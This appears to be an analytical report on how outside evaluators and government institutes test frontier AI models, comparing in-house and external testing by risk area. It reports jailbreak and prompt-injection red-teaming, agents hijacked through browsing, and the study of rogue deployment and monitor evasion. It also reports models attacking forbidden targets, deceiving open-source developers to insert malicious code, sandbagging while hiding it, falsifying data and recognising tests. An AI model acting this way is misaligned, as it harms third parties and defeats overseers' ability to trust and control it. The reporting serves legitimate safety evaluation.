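Evaluators compete with developers for staff because the same skills are useful to both. Barnes said that METR's main constraint was growing its team, and that rapidly rising pay at AI companies made recruitment harder. In 2024 the best-paid employee listed in METR's tax filing received about $274,000, including pay from a related organisation. METR now advertises base salaries competitive with those at top developers. In spring 2026 it hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes and took on some of its contractors full time.

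Some people have worked in several parts of the field. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, known for his research at Redwood, now appears on METR's staff list.

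These moves spread knowledge that a company would otherwise keep to itself. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people expert enough to do this work will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A ban on former colleagues would therefore exclude many of the best candidates.

Evaluators' ties to developers can also make criticism uncomfortable. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It says its conflict-of-interest policy weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. Such ties could affect results, but the disclosures are not evidence that they have.

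Personal history can also make an evaluator more critical. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher on Apollo's board, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to the organisations that test them. Apollo requires staff with a financial interest, such as shares in a developer, to step aside, but loyalty and resentment are harder to regulate.

### Capacity or access

Developers have sometimes attributed the lack of outside testing to a shortage of capable evaluators. In an online exchange some years ago, an Anthropic employee argued that the field urgently needed at least one widely respected outside organisation, and that Anthropic could not directly supply it.

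A METR staff member replied that developers' unwillingness to provide access and information was the larger obstacle. METR admitted that its capacity was limited and that it could not promise thorough tests for every leading developer at short notice. But it said some useful work needed little labour, such as commenting on a proposed evaluation protocol, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing one employee inside a company to observe. If METR lacked the staff to run a test for a developer with which it had a formal agreement, it expected to say publicly that the missing test was its own fault.

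METR wrote that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit, because it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to publish its findings. More staff would not have solved either problem. But METR also said that any expansion into outside evaluation would depend partly on whether it could hire the right people without neglecting its research.

By 2026 some developers had become much more open. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that METR was right about how much a small team could achieve with good access.

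Longer projects need far more people. Six evaluators from Apollo Research spent four months on a pilot at OpenAI that covered training, evaluation and internal use of models. They made up about a sixth of the staff Apollo had reported earlier in the year. Similar projects at five developers at once would require 30 people, almost all of that staff. Apollo also says a staff shortage is the main obstacle to its monitoring work.

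Independent evaluators still have too little time to test models before release. SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, although the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also tests AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Extra staff could run more tests in parallel, but they could not repeat a surprising result after access had ended.

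The limits on external evaluation have therefore changed only in part. The supply of trained people now limits how many developers can have evaluators working inside them for months. METR's new funding should ease that shortage, though training evaluators takes longer than raising money. For tests shortly before a release, the developer is still the limiting factor, and it could remove much of the problem by starting the tests earlier.

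### When the same few groups examine everyone

Apollo Research's job advertisement *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)* (2026) claims that Apollo works with every frontier developer. METR has worked with five. Working with several developers lets an evaluator compare them. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that researchers need to observe several companies' models to distinguish a general pattern from a quirk of one system.

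METR needed access to more than one company to reach the industry-wide conclusion in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report combined METR's own tests with public reports and incidents of agent misbehaviour that companies had told METR about privately. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

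If METR or Apollo has a blind spot, it may affect the assessment of several developers at once. Government bodies may not correct it, since they rely on some of the same evaluators. UK AISI helps fund METR, and METR also advises the European AI Office. SecureBio belongs to a group that will spend three years developing evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the European Commission. If a developer already uses SecureBio's virology test, a regulator will learn less from running the same test than from running a different one.

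A change of plan at one specialist can also affect the whole industry. Apollo announced in May 2026 that evaluations had become its second priority, behind research into how scheming arises. Its reason was that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo still regards rounds of testing as central to its research, but few other organisations could take over if it did fewer tests for developers.

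Evaluators with several clients hold confidential information about companies that compete with each other. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality into which METR sorts what it knows, the strictest of which restricts information even within the organisation. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account, and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case.

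Widely used tests can also lose their value if developers learn the answers. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' results on these with their results on the rest. It gives developers only overall scores, so they cannot train a model to do well on particular questions.

Evaluators and developers depend on each other. METR's published list of risk assessments includes twelve evaluations of particular models in partnership with a developer, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic. If either company withdrew, METR would lose a large part of this work. A developer that dropped METR would attract attention, but it could hire another evaluator.

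Newer evaluators could reduce this concentration. xAI, for example, names LatchBio as an outside evaluator that tests its models before and after release. More evaluators would bring different methods and make the field less vulnerable to the failure of one group, but would also make it easier for a developer to choose one that asks for less access or is slower to criticise.

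## Government institutes as evaluators

A government can fund evaluators itself, so they don't depend on donors or on fees from developers. At least nine countries have set up institutes to study AI risks, but few of these institutes get access to models before release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, claimed in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, as IBTimes UK reported in *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

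### Staff, money and remit

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and added that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and, on criminal misuse, with the Home Office.

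UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, more than twice as many as Apollo Research. Its staff came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. DSIT set aside £240 million for the institute over the four financial years to 2029/30 (*£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*). That averages £60 million a year, close to the annual budget of about £66 million reported in Mint's *AI oversight*. The Treasury promised another £120 million in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

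CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. In June 2025 the department announced that CAISI would replace the US AI Safety Institute and serve as the industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). By November 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

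CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years. METR took in more than $10 million in 2024. Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. A bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

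### The agreements with developers

Neither institute has a legal right to inspect a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. The American institute announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

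The American agreements let the government test models before and after release, including in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. UK AISI has separate agreements that give it early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

### How a test runs

A developer first decides which versions of the model to hand over. NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none. When evaluators test the safeguards themselves, it also helps if the developer explains how the parts work.

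The time allowed for evaluations varies widely, and NIST's announcement mentions no minimum. UK AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, six days after Anthropic announced it. The institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted months and covered two product launches.

The institute then runs its own tests. In the US, specialists from other agencies may join in and share their findings through a government task force that CAISI convenes. The evaluators report the weaknesses they find to the developers, who try to fix them and may ask for another round of tests. Xander Davies, who leads a team at UK AISI that attacks models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming), told The New York Times that companies work with his team to strengthen their systems. UK AISI also shares what it learns with Britain's national security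 agencies.

Much less reaches the public, especially from CAISI. In August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The center still issues other documents, and NIST lists new guidance from it on handling incidents during training and evaluation. CAISI's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features only one model assessment, which concerns a Chinese open-weight model. Outsiders therefore have little chance to check what CAISI concluded about unreleased American models. UK AISI, by contrast, regularly publishes scores, with a description of the test and its weaknesses.

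### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests only a narrow skill, while a real attacker has to chain many together. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

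The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. This implies that its seven failed attempts reached about step 18 on average, still further than the Opus 4.6 average.

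Anthropic later gave the AI Security Institute a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute published these results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026.

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had always failed. A real improvement is therefore likely, and UK AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump between versions without a new release. This means a pre-release test result may already be out of date by the time customers get the model.

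Both simulations were easier than many real targets. Nobody defended the networks, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with some access to the network. UK AISI inferred that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It plans to add active defenders. The institute also needs harder short tasks, since Mythos Preview solved the six longest in its standard collection every time, even with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens.

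### Months of work on biological safeguards

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards OpenAI uses to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August. The evaluators looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that work across many harmful requests. These are more serious than a single failed refusal, which may be an accident, because an attacker could rely on them.

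OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the arrangement. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal rules on biological misuse. The evaluators could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them see why an attack had worked or failed. OpenAI turned off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that the evaluators could continue testing, and turned off some protections so that they could examine others separately.

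Teams from UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led the company to change its software or how it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain the filters that detect dangerous content. Testing the complete product was particularly useful because the evaluators found settings that let harmful material through unchecked.

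According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. The evaluators could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. An ordinary attacker who triggered that many would probably lose their account before finding a jailbreak that worked.

OpenAI's account does not give the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the changes, so readers can't tell how much stronger the safeguards became. The evaluators' unusual access also makes it hard to judge real-world risk from the findings. Some of the weaknesses would have been very difficult to find without that access, which is a good reason to grant it, but it also means that criminals could not easily find and use every weakness in the dozen reports.

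The method also makes evaluators less independent, because those who spend months helping to improve a system have a stake in its success. This hardly matters for finding and fixing faults. But if regulators or the public want a verdict on whether the finished safeguards are good enough, they would do better to ask evaluators who had no part in building them.

### A security test of ChatGPT Agent

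In July 2025, CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. An agent that can browse websites and use a person's accounts is a new target for attackers, who may be able to turn it against that person. OpenAI gave CAISI's experts early access so they could learn how the system was built, and they then tested the released version.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in an OpenAI agent. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that other protections made the flaws harmless. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

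CAISI's team included experts in both conventional software security and AI models. An evaluator who knew only software security might have stopped at the first conclusion, and one who knew only AI models might never have found the flaws. The team also used ChatGPT Agent to help with the search. The quick repair is also a good sign, although it was partly due to how well defined the problem was. A developer can fix a software flaw much faster than it can change a model's tendency to deceive.

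However, the flaws were in a product that people were already using, so this was not strictly a pre-release test. Early access had not been enough to find them before the launch. The case is better evidence for continuing to test after release than for relying on tests before it.

### What public status adds

Public funding gives an institute some freedom from the companies it tests. If OpenAI disliked a finding by UK AISI, it could withhold access to its next model but could not cut the institute's budget.

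Security clearances matter most where the knowledge needed for a test is secret, as with nuclear weapons. Even for hacking, where much of the knowledge is public, officials may know about attacks that private evaluators don't. Government evaluators can also report their full findings to people with clearance when publishing them would help attackers.

An institute's official standing also makes it easier to act on results. After its first test of Mythos Preview, UK AISI could direct companies to the government's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice on cyber defence. UK AISI was also the only government body outside the US to which Anthropic gave the model for safety testing.

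An institute that can only advise can't prevent a bad release. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the British MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that UK AISI's pre-release work had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. Her criticism is of the institute's powers more than its tests. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

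The government that runs an institute may also want investment or other support from AI developers, which gives its ministers a reason to avoid a public quarrel with them. On the day Britain renamed UK AISI, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. A new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, separate from the institute, will get up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models. Neither deal pays UK AISI, and there is no sign that either has softened its findings.

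### When access becomes a political question

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Parliament that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold newer models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Neither company responded when ITPro asked them to confirm this for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the restrictions did not affect every model.

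Britain regained access in October after talks with the US government. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that Narayan had announced the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When a journalist asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

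The episode revealed a weakness in UK AISI's position that more funding can't fix. The institute has several times CAISI's budget, but the companies it most needs to test are American and have to consider what the US government wants. A private American evaluator such as METR may be less exposed to a dispute between governments.

CAISI doesn't have this problem, but it is more exposed to changes in the White House. It lost two directors in about three months in 2026. The administration removed Collin Burns within days of hiring him, after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If experience at a developer disqualifies people, CAISI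 will find it even harder to recruit experts.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. A better-funded institute might run better tests and still publish less about them.

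The center's official tasks can also conflict. It leads evaluations of American models that may threaten national security, but it must also protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, according to NIST. A damaging report on an American model could give foreign regulators an argument for stricter rules. Obernolte's bill would make the center harder to abolish, but that alone would not guarantee that it could publish such a report.

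## Which risks are tested in-house and which outside

Outsiders test some risks far more than others. GPT-6 Astra is the best recent example because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers every major risk and usually identifies who built each test. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. In biology, "High" means a model could give a beginner meaningful help with a known threat, and "Critical" means it could help an expert develop a new one or do all the work without a human. OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cyber attack, and below High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

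| Risk | Who built the tests of Astra | Who ran them | Did outside results feed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific, Dyno Therapeutics and others | OpenAI; SecureBio ran a separate assessment | OpenAI mentions external testing but explains the rating by its own runs |
| Cyber attack | Builders of public benchmarks, OpenAI, Irregular | OpenAI; Irregular ran its own tests | Yes, OpenAI counts Irregular's work among the assessments behind the rating |
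| Automated AI research | OpenAI, partly from public material | OpenAI | OpenAI names no outside evaluator |
| Deception and alignment | OpenAI, UK AISI, Apollo Research | Each ran its own | OpenAI gives no threshold and doesn't say how much outside results counted |
| Safeguards | OpenAI, SecureBio, Gray Swan, four unnamed companies | Each ran its own | OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient; the weight of outside results is unclear |

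Outside organisations tested Astra for every risk except AI research, but their tests influenced the ratings less than OpenAI's own. In biology, OpenAI rated the model High because it exceeded provisional thresholds on three of four tests that OpenAI ran itself. SecureBio's findings appear separately, and OpenAI doesn't explain what it would have done if they had contradicted its own results.

### Other developers

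The next table covers three more companies. The Anthropic entries rely mainly on *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. The other entries use Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). All three companies have since released newer models and may have changed their practice. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, for example, includes an October 2026 card for Gemini 4 Argon. Where the table shows a dash, someone may still have run a test.

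| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | In-house tests, some built with SecureBio | One of four main risks | Assessed |
| Cyber attack | Five capability tests; UK AISI ran a separate one | One of four main risks | Assessed |
| Automated AI research | In-house assessment; METR also tested Mythos 5 | One of four main risks | Not among the listed dual-use capabilities |
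| Deception and alignment | In-house audits; UK AISI and Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 | "Exploratory approach" | Assessed as "loss of control" |
| Safeguards | In-house and outside attacks, and rewards for people who find flaws | – | Assessed as "malicious use" |

It has been hard to find out which outside groups test Google DeepMind's models. *Frontier Safety*, the company's overview of its safety framework, says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog complained that Google had not named the outside testers of Gemini 3. Without names, nobody can ask the testers whether Google described their findings fairly. For the newer Gemini 4 Argon, at least one outside tester, UK AISI, is publicly known.

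xAI tested Grok 4.20 as a single agent unless it stated otherwise, although customers can also use the model as a team of agents. Dangerous behaviour that arises only when several agents work together could therefore escape most of these tests, whoever runs them.

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* places Meta's Muse Spark documents among those that discuss external evaluations much more explicitly than OpenAI's GPT-4 report did. This doesn't show which risks the external evaluators tested, so the table has no column for Meta.

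### Biology and chemistry

Outside specialists often build biology tests that the developer then runs and interprets. For one test of Astra, Velocity Bio, a company that makes laboratory measurements for drug discovery, supplied data on 411 variants of a human protein. OpenAI showed the model the measurements for about half of the variants and asked it to predict the rest. The data were unpublished, so Astra could not have memorised the answers.

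OpenAI set the provisional threshold at an R² of 0.60, where 1 means perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. Outsiders supplied the data and advised on the threshold, but OpenAI chose it, ran the test and interpreted the result. OpenAI assumes that how well a model makes predictions about this harmless protein indicates its ability to design something dangerous, and a low score is reassuring only if that assumption holds.

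Another test shows how much a result can depend on who scores it. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI write 60 questions about practical knowledge that people usually gain only in a laboratory. Astra answered 63% correctly, well below the 80% threshold, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, and OpenAI used this higher figure. This is the cautious choice, but it means the test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from one that refuses many questions.

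OpenAI and SecureBio also appear to have run the same virology questions separately. Excluding refusals, OpenAI's figures imply a score of about 60%, and SecureBio reported 57.8%. Both are far above the 31% threshold that OpenAI derived from human experts' scores. The close agreement makes a mistake in running the test unlikely. But because both teams used the same questions, it can't show whether those questions measure what an attacker would need.

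Chemical risk gets much less attention from both developers and outside evaluators. OpenAI concentrates on biology, where it expects the worst harm, and uses those results to rate both biological and chemical risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included no internal or external test of chemical risk. Anthropic gave the later Opus 5 a single rating for chemical and biological weapons.

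### Cyber attack

Developers can test hacking skills with public benchmarks, and specialist companies have built large collections of their own. OpenAI tested Astra on four public benchmarks and two of its own. Astra got a perfect score on one public benchmark, ExploitBench, but OpenAI warned that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark with flaws that became public only after the model's knowledge cutoff.

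OpenAI ran the most demanding test in-house. Its security experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and to turn them into working attacks. The model had web access and could direct up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

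Irregular, the outside evaluator, gave Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened (strongly defended) target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

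OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on attacks against hardened systems, so its own tests support the rating more directly than Irregular's do. Irregular worked without access to the public internet, which may explain part of the difference in results, and the two teams may have meant different things by "hardened". The in-house team produced the more alarming result, and OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards as a consequence. This is evidence against the suspicion that in-house tests always make a model look safer than it is, though imperfect evidence, since a reputation for powerful hacking skills can also attract customers.

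Whether a test is in-house or external can also vary by company. Irregular ran CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, on Astra, while Anthropic includes the same benchmark among its own capability evaluations of Claude Opus 5. UK AISI separately tested how well Opus 5 could attack a simulated network.

### Autonomy and automated AI research

Tests of whether a model can do AI research are the most firmly in-house part of the Astra evaluation. For one test, OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its own research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Six of the 41 tasks required the model to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training set-ups without a hint of what to look for. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 tasks. OpenAI considered this a meaningful improvement but still below the level that would suggest a High rating.

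An outsider could not have built this test, because the bugs come from OpenAI's private code. The same is true of a test in which Astra had to write fast programs for OpenAI's own hardware. But the other three tests need no company secrets. In one, the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip.

Anthropic has involved METR in testing for automated AI research. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers in this area, and reported in its card that METR's testing was consistent with that judgment. METR's agreement is useful because the threshold for automated AI research matters a great deal to Anthropic.

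On 22 September 2026, METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which it describes as independent and carried out before deployment. It had published a similar evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's list of publications up to early November includes no evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. No reason is given in the list, but OpenAI may not have asked for an evaluation, METR may not have had time, or the two may not have agreed on terms. METR's work on Opus 5.5 shows that an outside evaluation of a leading model was possible that month.

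### Deception and alignment

Both developers and outsiders test alignment, and their results can differ widely because they tempt the model in different ways. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test from some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark. The model was supposed to break into one system and retrieve a hidden item, but OpenAI placed a second copy of the item on nearby equipment that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden equipment in 55% of attempts, and Astra did so in none.

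In a different test, UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises that were difficult, in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked the suppliers of open-source software. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and making useful contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. When UK AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, Astra did this in 2 of 500 samples.

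Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks harmed nobody. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. UK AISI could not yet tell how far this had influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much less worrying. Even so, a reader who knew only the in-house test might have concluded that Astra reliably respects such limits, a conclusion OpenAI itself warned against.

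Some alignment tests are practical only for the developer. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra would have continued them. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider could write realistic coding tasks but would struggle to match a sample of real requests from OpenAI's staff.

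Tests of monitoring are similarly split between UK AISI and OpenAI. UK AISI measured abilities that could help a model avoid detection. It found that Astra, without writing down any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested actual monitors. When it told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, whereas the same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. UK AISI stressed that it had not tested whether Astra could evade monitoring, so readers depend largely on OpenAI for evidence on this question.

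Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Because of this awareness and the short test period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

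Published reports give much more space to developers' own alignment work than to that of outsiders. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) reports that the 122-page Claude 4 system card had 29 pages on Anthropic's alignment assessment and only 2 on external evaluations. Page counts are a crude measure, since one outside finding can matter more than twenty pages of routine results, but they give a sense of how much more evidence the developer was able to collect.

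### Safeguards

Developers are most willing to let outsiders test their models when the task is to try to break safeguards. OpenAI gave four private companies access to Astra through a special interface that showed which layer of protection had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI does not name the companies, so readers cannot judge their skill.

OpenAI's internal search had more success. Its automated attackers had access to the model's private reasoning and the company's secret rules, and they found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software. OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks. This doesn't prove that the in-house team was better than the outside companies, because the team had information that a real attacker would lack, and OpenAI may not have judged both sets of findings by the same criteria.

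SecureBio tested the biological safeguards with harmful and harmless requests. Astra's safeguards were stricter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66%, but it also answered fewer of the harmless ones, 95% compared with 99%. Astra still failed to refuse about one in six harmful requests, though SecureBio has pointed out in earlier work that such answers vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

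Gray Swan, which makes tools for attacking AI systems, hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can keep changing their safeguards until the day of release, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem UK AISI found in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. OpenAI relied instead on red-teaming campaigns it had organised with other outsiders.

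### Why the work divides this way

Judging by the Astra evaluation, hazard seems to limit what developers and testers publish more than it limits who tests. More outside organisations contributed to the biology tests than to those for any other risk, even though biology involves some of the most dangerous knowledge. OpenAI kept its detailed attack scenarios out of the public card but shared them with selected outsiders, and 25 scientists and biosecurity experts attended a two-day workshop on future threats. In cybersecurity, Irregular found severe, previously unknown flaws in real products and took responsibility for reporting them. Nuclear weapons are a special case because the law restricts who may know the relevant secrets.

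The need for specialists explains much more. OpenAI depends on virologists and laboratories for questions and unpublished data that it could not easily produce itself. But expertise better explains who builds a test than who runs it. Once SecureBio has written a set of questions, any developer can run them. OpenAI's own security experts ran the hardest hacking test.

Developers run several tests in-house because these require access to training and internal systems. Only OpenAI could compare Astra with earlier models on its employees' past work or test its own monitors directly. It could also identify which alignment tests it had written after training ended, which matters because a model may behave well on a test that resembles its training. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reported in 2025 that internal evaluations ran on the company's own infrastructure, while outsiders used the API, the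 interface through which customers' software reaches the model. But such limits are partly a choice, since METR and Redwood Research later attacked OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company.

The resources required affect who can run the largest experiments. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its retraining of gpt-oss but not to repeat it, arguing that few organisations other than major AI companies had the infrastructure and skill to do so. The automated attacks on Astra's safeguards also needed a lot of computing power. One part used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class AI chips, or about 23 years on a single chip.

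Cost cannot explain why OpenAI named no outside evaluator for automated AI research. In one test of this risk, the model has to improve small open-source models in twelve tasks, with one chip and five hours for each. A single round takes at most 60 chip-hours, which METR or UK AISI could easily afford.

Commercial secrecy is a better explanation for keeping the research tests in-house. A competitor that saw a collection of OpenAI's real bugs would learn what the company was working on, and tests of OpenAI's hardware might reveal even more. OpenAI's contracts with assessors treat the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. But secrecy doesn't explain why outsiders did not run the tests based on public material, and Anthropic let METR examine the same risk.

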